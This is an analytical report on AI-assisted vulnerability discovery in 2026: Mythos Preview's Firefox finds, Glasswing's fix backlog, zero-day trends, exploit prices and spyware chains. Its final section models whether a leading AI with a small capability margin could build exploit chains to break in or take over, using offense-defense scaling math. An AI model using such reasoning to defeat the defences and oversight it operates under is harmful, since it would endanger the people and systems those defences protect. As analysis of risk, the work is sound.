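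Using Mythos Preview, the system found 271 bugs that Mozilla fixed in Firefox 150 in April. Mozilla rated 180 of them high severity, 80 moderate and 11 low. A high rating means that normal behaviour, such as visiting a web page, can trigger the flaw. Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in total that month, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. Outsiders reported 41 of the 423, and fuzzing and other techniques that didn't use the new system found about 37.

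Mozilla normally keeps such reports private for months, but it released 12 of them early. One flaw was 15 years old and another was 20. A third was in code that Mozilla's staff and outside researchers had fuzzed extensively.

A fourth flaw was in the code for tables on web pages. A page can make a table cell extend over all the remaining rows, and having more than 65,535 of those rows causes an integer overflow. A very small test file triggers the flaw, but fuzzers missed it for years, probably because random changes would rarely combine that setting with so many rows.

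Finding other flaws on the list required understanding what the code was for. In one, the sandboxed process could send a wallpaper image to Firefox's privileged main process, which would decode it. This doesn't cause a crash, so finding the flaw depends on noticing that the wrong process is decoding untrusted data. Apple had made the same mistake with GIFs in iMessage.

Mozilla said in April it had seen no bug that an elite human researcher could not have found, according to The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos*. If so, these flaws survived because no expert had examined that code closely enough, and the model's main advantage was that Mozilla could run it on far more code than its experts had time to read.

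### Chrome, Windows and Apple's systems

The two Chrome versions that Google released in June 2026 averaged 536 security fixes, compared with about 45 in each of the previous 23 versions, according to figures in Asharq Al-Awsat's *Google* (2026). Google doesn't give the severity of these bugs or the share that AI found. Outsiders contributed too, and by March, Chrome had received more bug reports than in all of 2025.

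Microsoft's increase came later and was larger. It fixed more than 1,400 flaws in October (Krebs, 2026, *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws*), more than the 1,261 it fixed in all of 2020, its previous record year. At least 78 of the October flaws were critical. Microsoft attributes the volume to language models.

Apple, by contrast, fixed bugs at roughly the same pace as the year before, with 482 by about the end of July 2026, according to an independent count. It may have fewer flaws left, or it may be using AI less. It may also combine several fixes in one entry or leave some out, as it did for weeks with two of the kernel flaws in DarkSword. Calif's quick success with macOS makes it hard to believe that few flaws were left.

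The clearest evidence for Android comes from the Linux kernel, on which Android is built. Anthropic (2026) lists two high-severity use-after-free flaws in the kernel that let an ordinary program gain higher privileges, but does not say whether they work on a phone. The same list includes flaws in open-source code that reads images, subtitles and XML, the kind of code where many zero-click chains start.

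### Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic (2026) announced Project Glasswing, which gave selected defenders access to Mythos Preview before models of similar strength became widely available. The launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic said the model had already found high-severity flaws in every major operating system and browser.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by 22 May, Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws rated high or critical. Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic for many websites, found 2,000 bugs in its own systems and rated 400 of them high or critical. Outsiders can't check the overall total, because partners often fix their own products without publishing what they found.

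Better figures exist for the open-source software that Anthropic scanned itself. By May, reviewers, nearly all from independent security firms, had examined 1,752 findings that the model had rated high or critical. They confirmed 1,587 as real flaws, but only 1,094 as high or critical. The software's maintainers were stricter. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) compares findings that both Claude and the maintainers had rated. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to only 51.3%.

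It is less clear how much of this required Mythos Preview. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier denies that the model finds flaws better than others do and criticises Anthropic for withholding details. Anthropic points out that Mozilla found over ten times as many flaws in Firefox 150 with Mythos Preview as it found in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6, a weaker model that was already public. Mozilla also thinks each better model improved its results. But it had started with small experiments and greatly improved its search system by the time it tested Mythos Preview, so the tenfold difference isn't all due to the model.

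Other models have improved. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that on CyberGym, an academic test of finding vulnerabilities, language models found under 20% of the flaws at the beginning of 2025 and over 85% in 2026. Models now score so high that the test can no longer show much difference between the best ones. In May, Anthropic believed that many public models could find large numbers of flaws, but not the most sophisticated ones, and could not exploit flaws as well as Mythos Preview.

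### The backlog of unfixed flaws

Anthropic's dashboard shows how few of the open-source findings had led to a fix by 2 November 2026.

| Stage | Number of findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates found by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Fixed by maintainers | 629 |

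The biggest drop is at the first step, where six security firms reproduce each finding and write a report. Anthropic says this human review is the step that limits the rate. To get around this limit, Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports to maintainers without an outside check, in some cases because the maintainers had asked for everything.

Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reports a much lower number of fixes from VulnCheck, a company that sells vulnerability data. VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, compared the two sets of figures. The dashboard's 629 includes every fix that maintainers have released, whether or not they answered the report, while the 217 depends on the status in the ledger. The dashboard's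 definition seems better for judging whether software has become safer. By that count, about 4,460 reported flaws had no known fix.

The two counts also show different trends. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) found only 15 new fixes in the ledger between early September and early November. Over the same period, the dashboard's count rose by 208, from 421 to 629. That is still far fewer than the nearly 12,000 new candidates. Some of the backlog is recent, since more than half of the reports entered the ledger after the September update.

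Maintainers also spend time on invalid reports. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer program curl, received 45 reports from Anthropic. Of the 34 published so far, he rejected 19 as not being vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low severity, and has yet to decide on nine. In the spring, several maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to write fixes.

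Companies that own the code can move faster. Over 100 people contributed code to Mozilla's effort. Google uses AI models to draft fixes for most Chrome vulnerabilities. Other models criticise the drafts and write tests before a developer reviews them. Even so, some serious flaws went unpatched for months. Google (2026) released Chrome 152 in August with fixes for two critical use-after-free flaws, one reported by an outsider on 27 March and the other by Google staff on 25 May. The first was in ANGLE, the graphics library that DarkSword's developers had exploited in Safari.

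AI-written fixes need this kind of checking. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet had ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 write fixes for six complex, high-impact flaws. The success rate was low. The models often closed only some of the routes to a flaw, or added a check that passed the tests but left the underlying mistake in place. An attacker could learn from such a fix where the flaw is and then exploit it by another route. Six difficult cases are weak evidence about ordinary bugs, though, and stronger models have come out since.

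The backlog has become riskier because different searchers now find the same flaws more often. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) gives this as a reason for publishing serious flaws 30 days after reporting them instead of 90, starting with reports made in January 2027. Anthropic is also giving maintainers who have already missed the old deadline another 30 days before it publishes. The shorter deadline puts pressure on slow maintainers, but some flaws will probably become public before a fix exists, as happened with the Pixel 9. It makes sense if attackers would soon have found those flaws anyway.

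### How many flaws an attacker could have used

Mozilla rated 180 of the Firefox flaws high-severity based on signs such as a use-after-free, generally without building exploits. An attacker would usually need to combine several flaws to take over a computer, and some of the 271 may be impossible to control well enough to exploit.

But an attacker doesn't need many usable flaws. Coruna's developers managed with one browser flaw for each range of iOS versions. The proportion of the high-severity flaws that were good enough to use is unknown, but even one in 20 would have left nine to choose from.

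The sandbox escapes are more surprising. At least four of the 12 published Firefox reports describe ways for a compromised web-page process to attack the main process, and Google's AI search had also found the 13-year-old escape in Chrome. Attackers in 2025 mostly escaped through the operating system or the graphics drivers, but the browsers' own code evidently still had escapes that the attackers had either not found or not needed.

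VulnCheck tracked 442 catalogued vulnerabilities credited to Anthropic, about 0.5% of the 93,450 published in 2026 by early November. It knew of attacks using only two of them, one of which was in Ghost, a system for publishing websites. The low number doesn't show that the finds are of little use to attackers, though VulnCheck takes it as a sign of that. Anthropic's purpose is to get flaws fixed before anyone can use them, and careful attackers rarely leave evidence of which flaws they have used.

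Some earlier defences held up well. Outside researchers had escaped Firefox's sandbox by tampering with prototypes, the shared templates from which a script's objects get their behaviour. Mozilla responded by locking the prototypes in the main process instead of fixing each case. Its logs record many failed attempts by the AI models to use this route.

### Whether new finds are drying up

In April, Firefox's chief technology officer, Bobby Holley, called the browser's defects "finite" and said that defenders could finally find them all. Two weeks later, Mozilla wrote that it had not yet done so. A first search of old code with a better tool should find many defects at first and then fewer, so the later months will give better evidence of whether the defects are running out.

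The number of security fixes in each Chrome release has come down a little. SecurityWeek's *Google AI Uncovers 13-Year-Old Chrome Flaw Amid Record Patching Pace* put the latest release in late July at 370 fixes, and Chrome 152 in August had 327, compared with the average of 536 in June. But Google was moving to a new version every two weeks, and a version that covers less time will contain fewer fixes even if bugs are found at the same rate. Both figures are still several times the old average.

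Microsoft's monthly fixes peaked more recently, in October, though one lower month since then is not enough to establish a decline. According to *Microsoft Fixes Nearly 1,100 Security Vulnerabilities* (Krebs, 2026), the company fixed nearly 1,000 flaws in September, over 1,400 in October and 1,093 in November, when the total for the year passed 5,100. A year earlier it had averaged about 100 a month. Of the November flaws, 535 let an attacker who already has some access gain more, as the later stages of an exploit chain do.

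Curl is the program most likely to be running out of serious flaws. In May, only one of the five findings listed as confirmed in the Mythos analysis turned out to be a vulnerability, and its severity was low. None of the later reports that Stenberg has finished assessing was more serious. Chrome and Firefox are much larger than curl, so they may not run out of serious flaws for a long time.

Programmers also keep adding flaws. In May, Google's AI checks on new Chrome code stopped more than 20 vulnerabilities before they reached users, and Google says scanning the whole code base in bulk can't keep up with the pace of changes. Google also scans the same code repeatedly, partly because a model may find something on one run that it missed on another, so a scan that finds nothing is weak evidence that the code has no flaws.

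The growing overlap between searchers could help estimate how many flaws remain. Ecologists use a similar method to count fish. They mark the fish they catch, release them and see how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. Suppose two teams each find 100 flaws. If 50 are the same, the estimated total is 100 × 100 / 50 = 200, but if only 10 are the same, it is 1,000. VulnCheck counted two duplicates in Anthropic's ledger in September and 1,670 in November. By this logic, the increase is encouraging because it suggests that fewer flaws remain, although some of the duplicates could be cases in which Claude found the same flaw twice.

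The method assumes that every flaw is equally easy to find and that the teams search independently, but neither is true here. A flaw that is obvious to one model is probably obvious to others, so the models' finds will overlap heavily even if many harder flaws remain. The estimate will then be too low, because it will leave out the flaws that only a stronger searcher could find.

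## What the cases have in common and what explains them

Individual cases can't show how common attacks on phones and browsers are, or whether they are becoming rarer. The broadest public record is Google's yearly count of zero-days, which covers every kind of product from phones to office firewalls. Charrier and colleagues counted 90 for 2025, compared with 78 in 2024 and 100 in 2023. Mobile operating systems accounted for 15 of the 90, compared with 9 in 2024 and 17 in 2023. Browsers accounted for less than a tenth of the 2025 total.

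Google could attribute 42 of the 90 zero-days exploited in 2025 to a likely attacker. Commercial surveillance vendors definitely or probably used 18 of those 42, according to The Record's *Google says 90 zero-days exploited in 2025 as commercial vendor activity grows*. Microsoft had the most zero-days of any maker, with 25, followed by Google with 11 and Apple with 8, according to SecurityWeek.

### Why the yearly counts can mislead

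Google can only count attacks that somebody noticed. It considers its figure for routers and firewalls too low because most of these devices can't run the software that detects intrusions on ordinary computers. Phones have a similar problem, since security software from other companies can inspect very little of an iPhone.

The total is also a count of flaws rather than attacks. A chain with three zero-days adds three, while a single-flaw attack like the one on Samsung's photo scanner adds at most one. The 15 mobile zero-days of 2025 could therefore have come from five chains of three or from 15 single-flaw attacks. If a new defence forces attackers to add another exploit to each chain, the count rises even though the attack has become harder.

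Better detection has the same effect. Kaspersky found the four zero-days of Operation Triangulation because it was monitoring its own office Wi-Fi. Without that monitoring, Google's total for 2023 might have been four lower, even though the attackers would have been just as active.

Google counts a flaw in the year it was disclosed, which can be later than the year attackers started using it. Attackers were using DarkSword's PAC bypass in November 2025, but Apple didn't disclose it until February 2026, so it should appear in the 2026 count. With numbers this small, the fall from 17 mobile zero-days to 9 and the rise back to 15 are very weak evidence of whether phones became more or less secure.

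*The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (Markovic, 2026) reports figures from Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026). The group recorded 141 exploited vulnerabilities from January to August 2026, more than the 127 in all of 2025. Zero-days rose from an average of 8 a month in 2025 to 11 in 2026. The totals appear to include zero-days, which would leave about 3 n-days a month in 2025 and 7 in 2026.

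In The Record, Greig (2026) quotes Google's researchers as saying that the increase did not come from "a flood of new zero-days". N-days grew faster, but zero-days still rose by more than a third. These figures cover all products, and the counts for the two companies in the cases moved in opposite directions. Apple had fixed two exploited zero-days by late September 2026, by Fadilpašić's count, compared with eight in all of 2025. Chrome alone had eight by early November, compared with 11 for all Google products in 2025. One or two recovered chains could account for much of either change.

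### What exploits cost

Prices are a second measure of how hard working chains are to get, since buyers will presumably pay more when chains are scarce. Apple pays its highest bounties for complete chains that work on its newest phones, and much less for parts of a chain. Google pays its highest bounty for a zero-click chain that takes over the Titan M2, the Pixel's security chip, and keeps its access, according to Help Net Security's *Google to pay up to $1.5 million*.

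Brokers buy exploits and resell them, mostly to governments, and some publish their offers. *How to Make $1.5 Million Hacking the iPhone and iPad* (Reisinger, 2016) reported that the broker Zerodium had tripled its offer for iPhone exploits. Security Affairs' *Android Zero-Day exploits are the most expensive* reported that Zerodium later offered more for Android exploits than for iPhone exploits for the first time. Zerodium explained that better security had made full Android chains very hard and slow to develop. ForkLog reports that Crowdfense, a better-funded Dubai broker, then outbid Zerodium. SecurityWeek reported the largest increase, by Operation Zero, the Russian broker that Peter Williams supplied with stolen exploits.

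| Buyer | Target | Earlier maximum | Later maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | iPhone, zero-click | $1 million | $2 million from November 2025 |
| Apple | iPhone, one-click | $250,000 | $1 million from November 2025 |
| Google | Pixel with Titan M2, zero-click | $1 million | $1.5 million in 2026 |
| Zerodium | iPhone | $500,000 | $1.5 million in 2016, later $2 million |
| Zerodium | Android, zero-click | Not known | $2.5 million |
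| Crowdfense | iPhone | Not known | $7 million |
| Crowdfense | Android | Not known | $5 million |
| Operation Zero | iPhone or Android | $200,000 | $20 million |

Apple's bonuses, for example for getting past Lockdown Mode, can bring its reward to more than $5 million.

The few documented payments are much smaller than the advertised offers. The security firm Azimuth charged $900,000 for access to the dead gunman's iPhone that the FBI wanted to unlock in the San Bernardino case, according to *Confirmed Historical Prices of Offensive Vulnerabilities and Exploits* (2026), an anonymous compilation that credits the Washington Post for the figure. Williams received $1.3 million for eight components, a small fraction of Operation Zero's advertised maximum, though he wasn't selling complete chains. A broker can also get publicity from a huge offer that it rarely has to pay.

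The rise in offers could mean that phones have become harder to attack, that more buyers are competing, or both. ForkLog attributes it both to new brokers with more money and to faster updates from Apple and Google, which shortened the time an exploit stays useful.

Comparing rewards within one company's programme is more informative. Google cut its Chrome rewards in May 2026, then partly reversed the cut in October by quadrupling the base reward for a memory corruption flaw to $2,000 (Gangwar, 2026, *Google will pay you up to $20,000 for Chrome security bugs*). TechRadar reports that a full chain against Chrome can earn up to $250,000, which is 125 times as much. The gap partly reflects Google's priorities, since it is steering researchers away from flaws that AI can find. But the gap also suggests that Google can now get single flaws cheaply, while working chains are still scarce.

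An exploit chain loses most of its value once fixes are out. In April 2026 a seller on the dark web asked $50,000 for a one-click exploit for iOS 18 to 18.7, according to dbugs' *Sale of a one‑click iOS exploit* (2026). The listing, which nobody has verified, included GHOSTBLADE, the spyware used with DarkSword, so the seller may have been charging for code that had already been public for three weeks.

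### The attacks side by side

The table covers attacks that somebody carried out or very probably attempted. It excludes Project Zero's Pixel chains and Calif's exploits because they were research.

| Attack | Entry point | Flaws | Whose code failed | Zero-day or n-day | Who caught it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eden, 2019 | WhatsApp audio call | Not public | WhatsApp | Zero-day | WhatsApp |
| FORCEDENTRY, 2021 | Image sent by iMessage | 1, plus a sandbox escape | Apple and Xpdf | Zero-day | Citizen Lab, from an activist's phone |
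| BLASTPASS, 2023 | Images in a Wallet pass | 1 known, plus an unrecovered escape | WebP's developers | Zero-day | Citizen Lab, from a civil society worker's phone |
| Triangulation, 2023 | Font in an iMessage attachment | 4 | Apple, including its chip | Zero-day | Kaspersky, on its own Wi-Fi |
| Samsung photo scanner, 2024–25 | Picture, probably sent by WhatsApp | 1 | Quramsoft | Probably zero-day | Google, after a lead from Meta |
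| Coruna, 2025 | Web page | 23 exploits in five chains | Apple | N-day in every attack Google saw | Google |
| Chrome on Windows, 2025 | Web page | 1 known, plus an unrecovered browser exploit | Google | Zero-day | Kaspersky |
| Chrome on Mali phones, 2025 | Web page | 3 | Google, Arm and Linux | At least one zero-day | Google |
| DarkSword, 2025 | Web page | 5 on any one phone | Apple and Google | Both | Google |
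| CoreGraphics, 2026 | Not known, possibly a PDF | 1 known | Apple | Zero-day | Meta |

WhatsApp and Google caught the attacks on their own products in the Eden and Mali cases, and outsiders caught the other eight. Some of the outsiders' discoveries depended on who the victim was. Citizen Lab needed people who would let it examine their phones, and the Triangulation attackers had targeted a security company that recorded its own network traffic. Attackers who avoid such victims may therefore be missing from this table.

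### Rare skill

Some of these exploits contain work that very few specialists could have done, such as FORCEDENTRY's improvised computer and Triangulation's use of a hidden hardware feature. But some of the groups that obtained DarkSword made basic mistakes just in using it.

But the skill is mostly in exploiting the flaws, which are often ordinary, such as the miscount in FORCEDENTRY or the wrong sum in Samsung's photo library. Project Zero's Pixel 9 flaws took days to find and weeks to exploit. Google's far higher reward for a full Chrome chain also fits this pattern.

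The skill isn't confined to a few secretive organisations. Calif, a small company, built its Mac exploit in about five days. Apple and Google also employ people who can do this work, so the main problem with rare skill as an explanation is that it can explain why few groups build chains, but not why defenders with similar skill left so many flaws to find. The defenders must have had too much code to examine or have been looking in the wrong places.

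### More flaws than defenders remove

If the software contained so many flaws that fixing most of them still left enough for an attack, attackers would always have something to use. The AI searches of 2026 support this, since they found hundreds of flaws in browsers that defenders had tested for years. Apple's pace of fixes had hardly changed by July, but its September releases fixed 273 flaws. Zero Day Initiative's *The Apple Security Update Review for September 2026* (2026) takes this as a sign that AI-assisted discovery had reached Apple too, although the total includes Macs, watches and other products.

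Attackers use very few of the flaws that exist. Markovic reports that Google knew of attacks on only about one in 431 of the vulnerabilities disclosed in 2026 by the end of August. But many of the rest are probably useless to attackers, so the number of usable flaws matters more than the total.

A simple calculation shows how much the number of usable flaws matters. Suppose a chain has four stages, each stage has 50 usable flaws, and defenders have a 95% chance of finding any given flaw. The chance that defenders find all 50 at one stage is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%, so attackers have at least one left 92% of the time. The chance that attackers have at least one left at all four stages is about 73%. If each stage had only ten usable flaws, that chance would be less than 3%. Real flaws vary in how hard they are to find, so these numbers are only illustrative. But the number of flaws can explain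 why long chains persist only if usable ones are plentiful at every stage.

Exploitable flaws seem plentiful at the first stage. Coruna's developers had a browser exploit for each range of iOS versions over more than four years, and Intellexa used one framework with five different flaws in Chrome's script engine. NSO also replaced its WhatsApp exploits quickly, although it may have had some in reserve.

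Flaws seem harder to replace in the later stages of a chain. Coruna relied on a single PPL bypass for iOS 15 and 16, though its developers had at least one spare. DarkSword's developers avoided needing such a bypass by writing everything in JavaScript. Apple also says a spyware chain costs millions of dollars to develop, which would be strange if every part were easy to replace. The explanation that there are many flaws to find is therefore strong for the code that first receives a stranger's data and weaker for the deepest defences.

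### The attacker's choice of path

An attacker needs only one path into a phone or browser, while its maker has to defend all of them. NSO sent FORCEDENTRY's file to one of the functions that Apple had left outside BlastDoor. Chrome's developers had blocked one special Windows value, so attackers used another. The Triangulation attackers chose a font instruction that ordinary fonts never contain. In all these cases, defenders had protected or tested something close to what the attackers used.

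This helps explain why the flaws were so often in obscure places. Defenders with limited time usually start with the code that seems most exposed, and attackers can look for the flaws that remain. They don't need to know what the defenders examined, because a working exploit is enough.

But attackers have less freedom than this suggests. Most paths to full control of a phone go through the kernel, and on iPhones also through PAC and the protection of memory tables. When Apple strengthens one of these points, it can disrupt many chains without knowing which flaws they use. Its tests of Memory Integrity Enforcement against old spyware chains are the best example. The Samsung attackers avoided the kernel by settling for the phone's photos and videos, but spyware that reads every app's messages usually can't avoid it.

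Vendors also have to cover many phones, because a government customer wants to reach whichever one the target owns, so one path is not enough for long. The Samsung exploit supported seven versions of the photo library, and Coruna's developers needed 23 exploits to cover four years of iPhones. That is still far less than Apple has to defend, but NSO needs hundreds of employees in large part to keep such a collection working.

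### Code from suppliers

The Samsung attack, which exploited Quramsoft's photo library, is the clearest case of a supplier's mistake. Project Zero's Pixel 9 chain also started in a supplier's code, in this case Dolby's decoder. In half of the attacks in the table, at least some of the faulty code came from outside the company whose product the attackers broke into.

However, Apple wrote the code that failed in Triangulation and CoreGraphics, and Google wrote the code that let attackers escape Chrome on Windows. Outside code was not always poorly examined either, since the WebP flaw used in BLASTPASS had survived years of fuzzing.

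Who wrote the code seems to matter less than whether anyone realised that strangers could reach it. Apple took the code that decoded FORCEDENTRY's scanner format from an open-source project and wrote the font instruction in Triangulation itself, but defenders seem to have forgotten both in a similar way. Using suppliers makes such forgetting more likely because each company can assume that another is responsible for the code.

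### Slow updates

Every Coruna attack that Google saw would have failed on an updated iPhone. So would the thefts that followed DarkSword's leak and probably the Pegasus infection in Serbia. The campaign that Sekoia described in November 2026 also depended on old software. On Android, it targeted outdated versions of Chrome and a Qualcomm driver, according to *Known flaws exploited on older iOS and Android*.

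AI may be making these attacks easier. Google's researchers think attackers may be using it to compare software versions and study fixes, because this takes less effort than discovering new zero-days. Their example from business software is a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access products that an AI research agent had found. One group was exploiting it within four days of its disclosure, and five more within a week. Google doesn't show that AI made the attackers this fast. But if exploits for phones followed as quickly, even people who update after a week or two would be at risk. Delays aren't always the owner's fault either, as the long wait for the Dolby fix on Pixels showed.

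Slow updates can't explain FORCEDENTRY, BLASTPASS or Eden, because no fix existed when those attacks took place. They partly explain DarkSword, which combined zero-days with n-days. So slow updates account for much of the recent mass theft, but governments would have kept breaking into selected phones even if everyone had installed each fix the day it came out.

The best explanation for why zero-days persist is that flaws are plentiful and attackers can choose among them. Neither would matter much without people who can turn flaws into reliable exploits, but the attackers don't have to be those people. Suppliers' code adds more flaws, but the supply doesn't depend on it.

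### The case that the defences are working

One could read the same cases as a success for defenders. In 2025, more than 2.35 billion Apple devices were in use, and Apple still saw system-level attacks on very few iPhone owners. For years, then, ordinary owners of updated phones had little to fear from these exploits. The Coruna and DarkSword thefts increased the risk mainly for people with old software.

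Attacks also take more work than they used to. Several chains from 2025 used three or more flaws, and brokers' offers for iPhone exploits have risen from $500,000 to several million dollars in about a decade. Google explains its higher bounties similarly, saying in a statement quoted in Security Affairs' *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Programs* that it keeps changing its products to make full chains more difficult.

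Some attackers seem to have moved to easier targets. Charrier and colleagues found 43 zero-days in business software and equipment in 2025, up from 36 a year earlier, and about half were in security and networking products. Many of those products had basic faults, such as failing to check their input. Browsers made up a much larger share of all zero-days in 2021 and 2022 than in 2025.

This reading is right that attacks have become more expensive, but some of its evidence is weak. The number of flaws per attack has not risen steadily. Triangulation used four in 2023, while the Samsung attackers needed one a year later and Project Zero's Pixel 9 chain needed two. Attacks were used narrowly partly because vendors chose to limit them, since every extra target increases the risk that somebody captures the exploit. And the share of zero-days in business products rose only from 46% to 48% between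 2024 and 2025, so most of the recent increase in business-product zero-days followed the rise in the overall total.

Some attackers also cannot switch to a different target. A ransomware gang can break into a company through its firewall instead of an employee's phone, but a government that wants a journalist's encrypted messages usually has to get into a phone. NSO's customers were willing to pay millions of dollars for that.

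## What the record implies for a leading AI facing many weaker ones

Small teams have repeatedly broken into phones and browsers that much larger organisations had tested for years. One could argue from this to AI as follows:

1. Strong defenders searched this software for years and still left usable flaws in it.
2. Small teams of experts found those flaws and built exploit chains from them.
3. A leading AI would stand to many weaker AIs as those teams stood to the defenders.
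4. A small capability margin could therefore be enough for the leading AI to break in.

The cases support the first two steps well. The comparison between the teams and a leading AI is much weaker, because the teams may have succeeded without being more capable than the defenders.

### Buterin and Kokotajlo on the size of a lead

The closest published debate is about *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others. In one of its endings, a company's AI takes over and kills almost everyone. Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, wrote a reply, which Kokotajlo (2025) reposted with his own comments in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*.

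Buterin thinks cybersecurity will eventually favour defence. A superintelligent bug finder would uncover many bugs if only attackers had one, but developers with good bug finders can run them on every new version and fix what they find before release. He expects flaws to remain in less important software and where people struggle to specify what a program should do. His evidence includes a falling number of bugs per thousand lines of code, though he took that trend from a survey compiled by an AI tool. He accepts that defence becomes unrealistic if one actor gets very far ahead of everyone else.

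Kokotajlo and Tom Davidson mostly disagree about how large a lead is too large. Kokotajlo thinks six months is probably too much. He would be more optimistic if several US companies stayed within three months of the leader and at least one of them had an AI that people could trust. He was discussing takeover in general, with bioweapons as his example, so this isn't an estimate for hacking. Davidson replied in the comments that a six-month delay seems fine, because rolling out the physical infrastructure for a takeover would take years.

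A lead in months is also a poor measure of the gap in ability. Buterin told the 80,000 Hours podcast that if every AI improves exponentially, the leader stays ahead by the same ratio. If growth is faster than exponential, the ratio increases, so a six-month lead becomes a larger advantage over time. Neither he nor Kokotajlo estimates what share of flaws only the leader would find, and the argument from exploit chains depends on that share.

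### How a weaker attacker can win

In *Why Information Security is Hard*, Ross Anderson, a computer scientist at Cambridge, described an attacker who beats a far stronger defender. The defender has 10 million hours of testing a year. After one year the defender has found 100,000 bugs and the attacker has found one, but there is only a 10% chance that the defender has found the attacker's bug. After ten years the defender will have found it, but by then the attacker will have nine more, and the defender is unlikely to know all of them.

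Paddy needs only that bugs are plentiful and that different testers find different ones. The spyware vendors may have been in a similar position. No public evidence shows that NSO's researchers were better than those at Apple or Google, and Project Zero, which works for a defender, built its own Pixel chain in under 20 person-weeks. Healey (2021) wrote in *Understanding the Offense's Systemwide Advantage in Cyberspace* that attackers had had the advantage across the internet for decades.

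If this is right, the human record doesn't show that a small margin is enough, because the attackers may not have had one. That isn't reassuring, because a leading AI would have the same structural advantage as the vendors, plus whatever its greater ability added. But many weaker AIs could also do what Paddy did, so the record gives no special reason to fear the leader.

On a phone, one flaw usually gives an attacker a sandboxed process and little else, so the common saying that attackers need one flaw while defenders must be perfect overstates the attackers' structural advantage. *The worst truism in information security* also objects that finding and fixing bugs isn't a security team's only job, and that imperfect defences are still worth having. Cloud Security Alliance's *Core Collapse* (2026) describes the chance of a breach as an "OR-of-ANDs", because an attacker needs only one working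 path, but every step along that path has to succeed.

### What happens when both sides search harder

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, ask who benefits when attackers and defenders both invest more. In their model, software contains N flaws. The attacker finds A of them, the defender finds D, and the defender fixes everything it finds. If the two search independently, the attacker can expect to keep

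A × (N − D) / N

flaws that the defender has missed. The table applies this to software with 1,000 flaws when both sides find the same number.

| Flaws each side finds | Flaws only the attacker has found |
|---|---|
| 10 | 9.9 |
| 100 | 90 |
| 500 | 250 |
| 900 | 90 |
| 990 | 9.9 |
| 1,000 | 0 |

At first, extra searching by both sides helps the attacker, because they seldom find the same flaws. Once each side finds more than half of the flaws, the defender has fixed so many that the attacker's advantage shrinks. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this OD-scaling, short for offensive-then-defensive. They predict the same pattern for ground invasions, where an army leaves gaps in its line until it is large enough to fill the whole front. They don't expect it for missile defence, because enough interceptors to surround a ship would probably get in one another's way.

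In *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea?* (2005), Rescorla argued that defenders seldom find the flaws attackers hold, so searching for flaws does little to deprive attackers of them. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, this holds while both sides find few flaws, but not once the defender finds most of them. Threatpost's *Zero-Day Market Economics Favor Incentives for Defensive Tools* reported that another model put the overlap between attackers' and defenders' finds at 9% in young software and 0.8% in mature products. Phones and browsers contain a lot of mature code. Both figures predate AI searches, which may overlap much more.

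Garfinkel and Dafoe assume that the two sides' discoveries are uncorrelated, that nobody adds new flaws, and that discoveries grow in proportion to effort until no flaws are left. They report that reasonable changes to these assumptions don't remove the pattern. More overlap between the two sides' discoveries helps the defender, and they think automated tools may produce more overlap than human searchers do. They conclude that better tools could help either side in the short run, but would favour defence in the long run if defenders could find the large majority of flaws faster than programmers added new ones.

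But an attacker who needs only a few flaws may still have enough when the balance "favours defence". In the table, the attacker has about ten flaws left after the defender has found 99% of them. In 2026, AI searches kept finding hundreds of flaws a month in some products, so nobody can assume that defenders have found 99%.

In the model, either side can also find any flaw if it tries hard enough. This no longer holds if the leader is sufficiently more capable. Suppose it can find all 1,000 flaws, but the weaker AIs cannot find 10 of them, however long they search. Once the weaker AIs have fixed the other 990, the leader still has those 10, so its advantage levels off there instead of falling to zero.

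### An illustration with assumed numbers

Whether a few leftover flaws are enough depends on how they are spread along a chain. The following numbers are assumptions to show how the calculation works, and nobody has measured them for a phone or a browser.

Suppose an attack needs k stages, each stage has n usable flaws, and only the leader can find a share m of them. By the same reasoning as in the earlier four-stage example, the leader has at least one exclusive flaw at a stage with probability 1 − (1 − m)ⁿ. It needs one at every stage, so the chance of a full chain is

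(1 − (1 − m)ⁿ)ᵏ

The leader can also use a flaw that the weaker AIs have found but nobody has fixed, provided the leader finds it too. Such flaws can be added to m. The table shows results for a chain of three stages.

| Usable flaws per stage | Only the leader finds | Found by others but not fixed | Chance at one stage | Chance of a full chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1% | 0% | 18% | 0.6% |
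| 20 | 5% | 0% | 64% | 26% |
| 100 | 1% | 0% | 63% | 25% |
| 20 | 0% | 5% | 64% | 26% |
| 20 | 1% | 5% | 71% | 36% |
| 20 | 1% | 10% | 90% | 74% |

A 1% margin is almost useless when each stage has 20 flaws, but with 100 it gives the leader a one-in-four chance. The leader's chances depend mostly on m multiplied by n, the number of exclusive flaws it can expect at each stage. Once that number reaches one, the leader has a substantial chance, even if its margin is small. Judging whether a small margin is enough therefore requires knowing how many usable flaws the software has.

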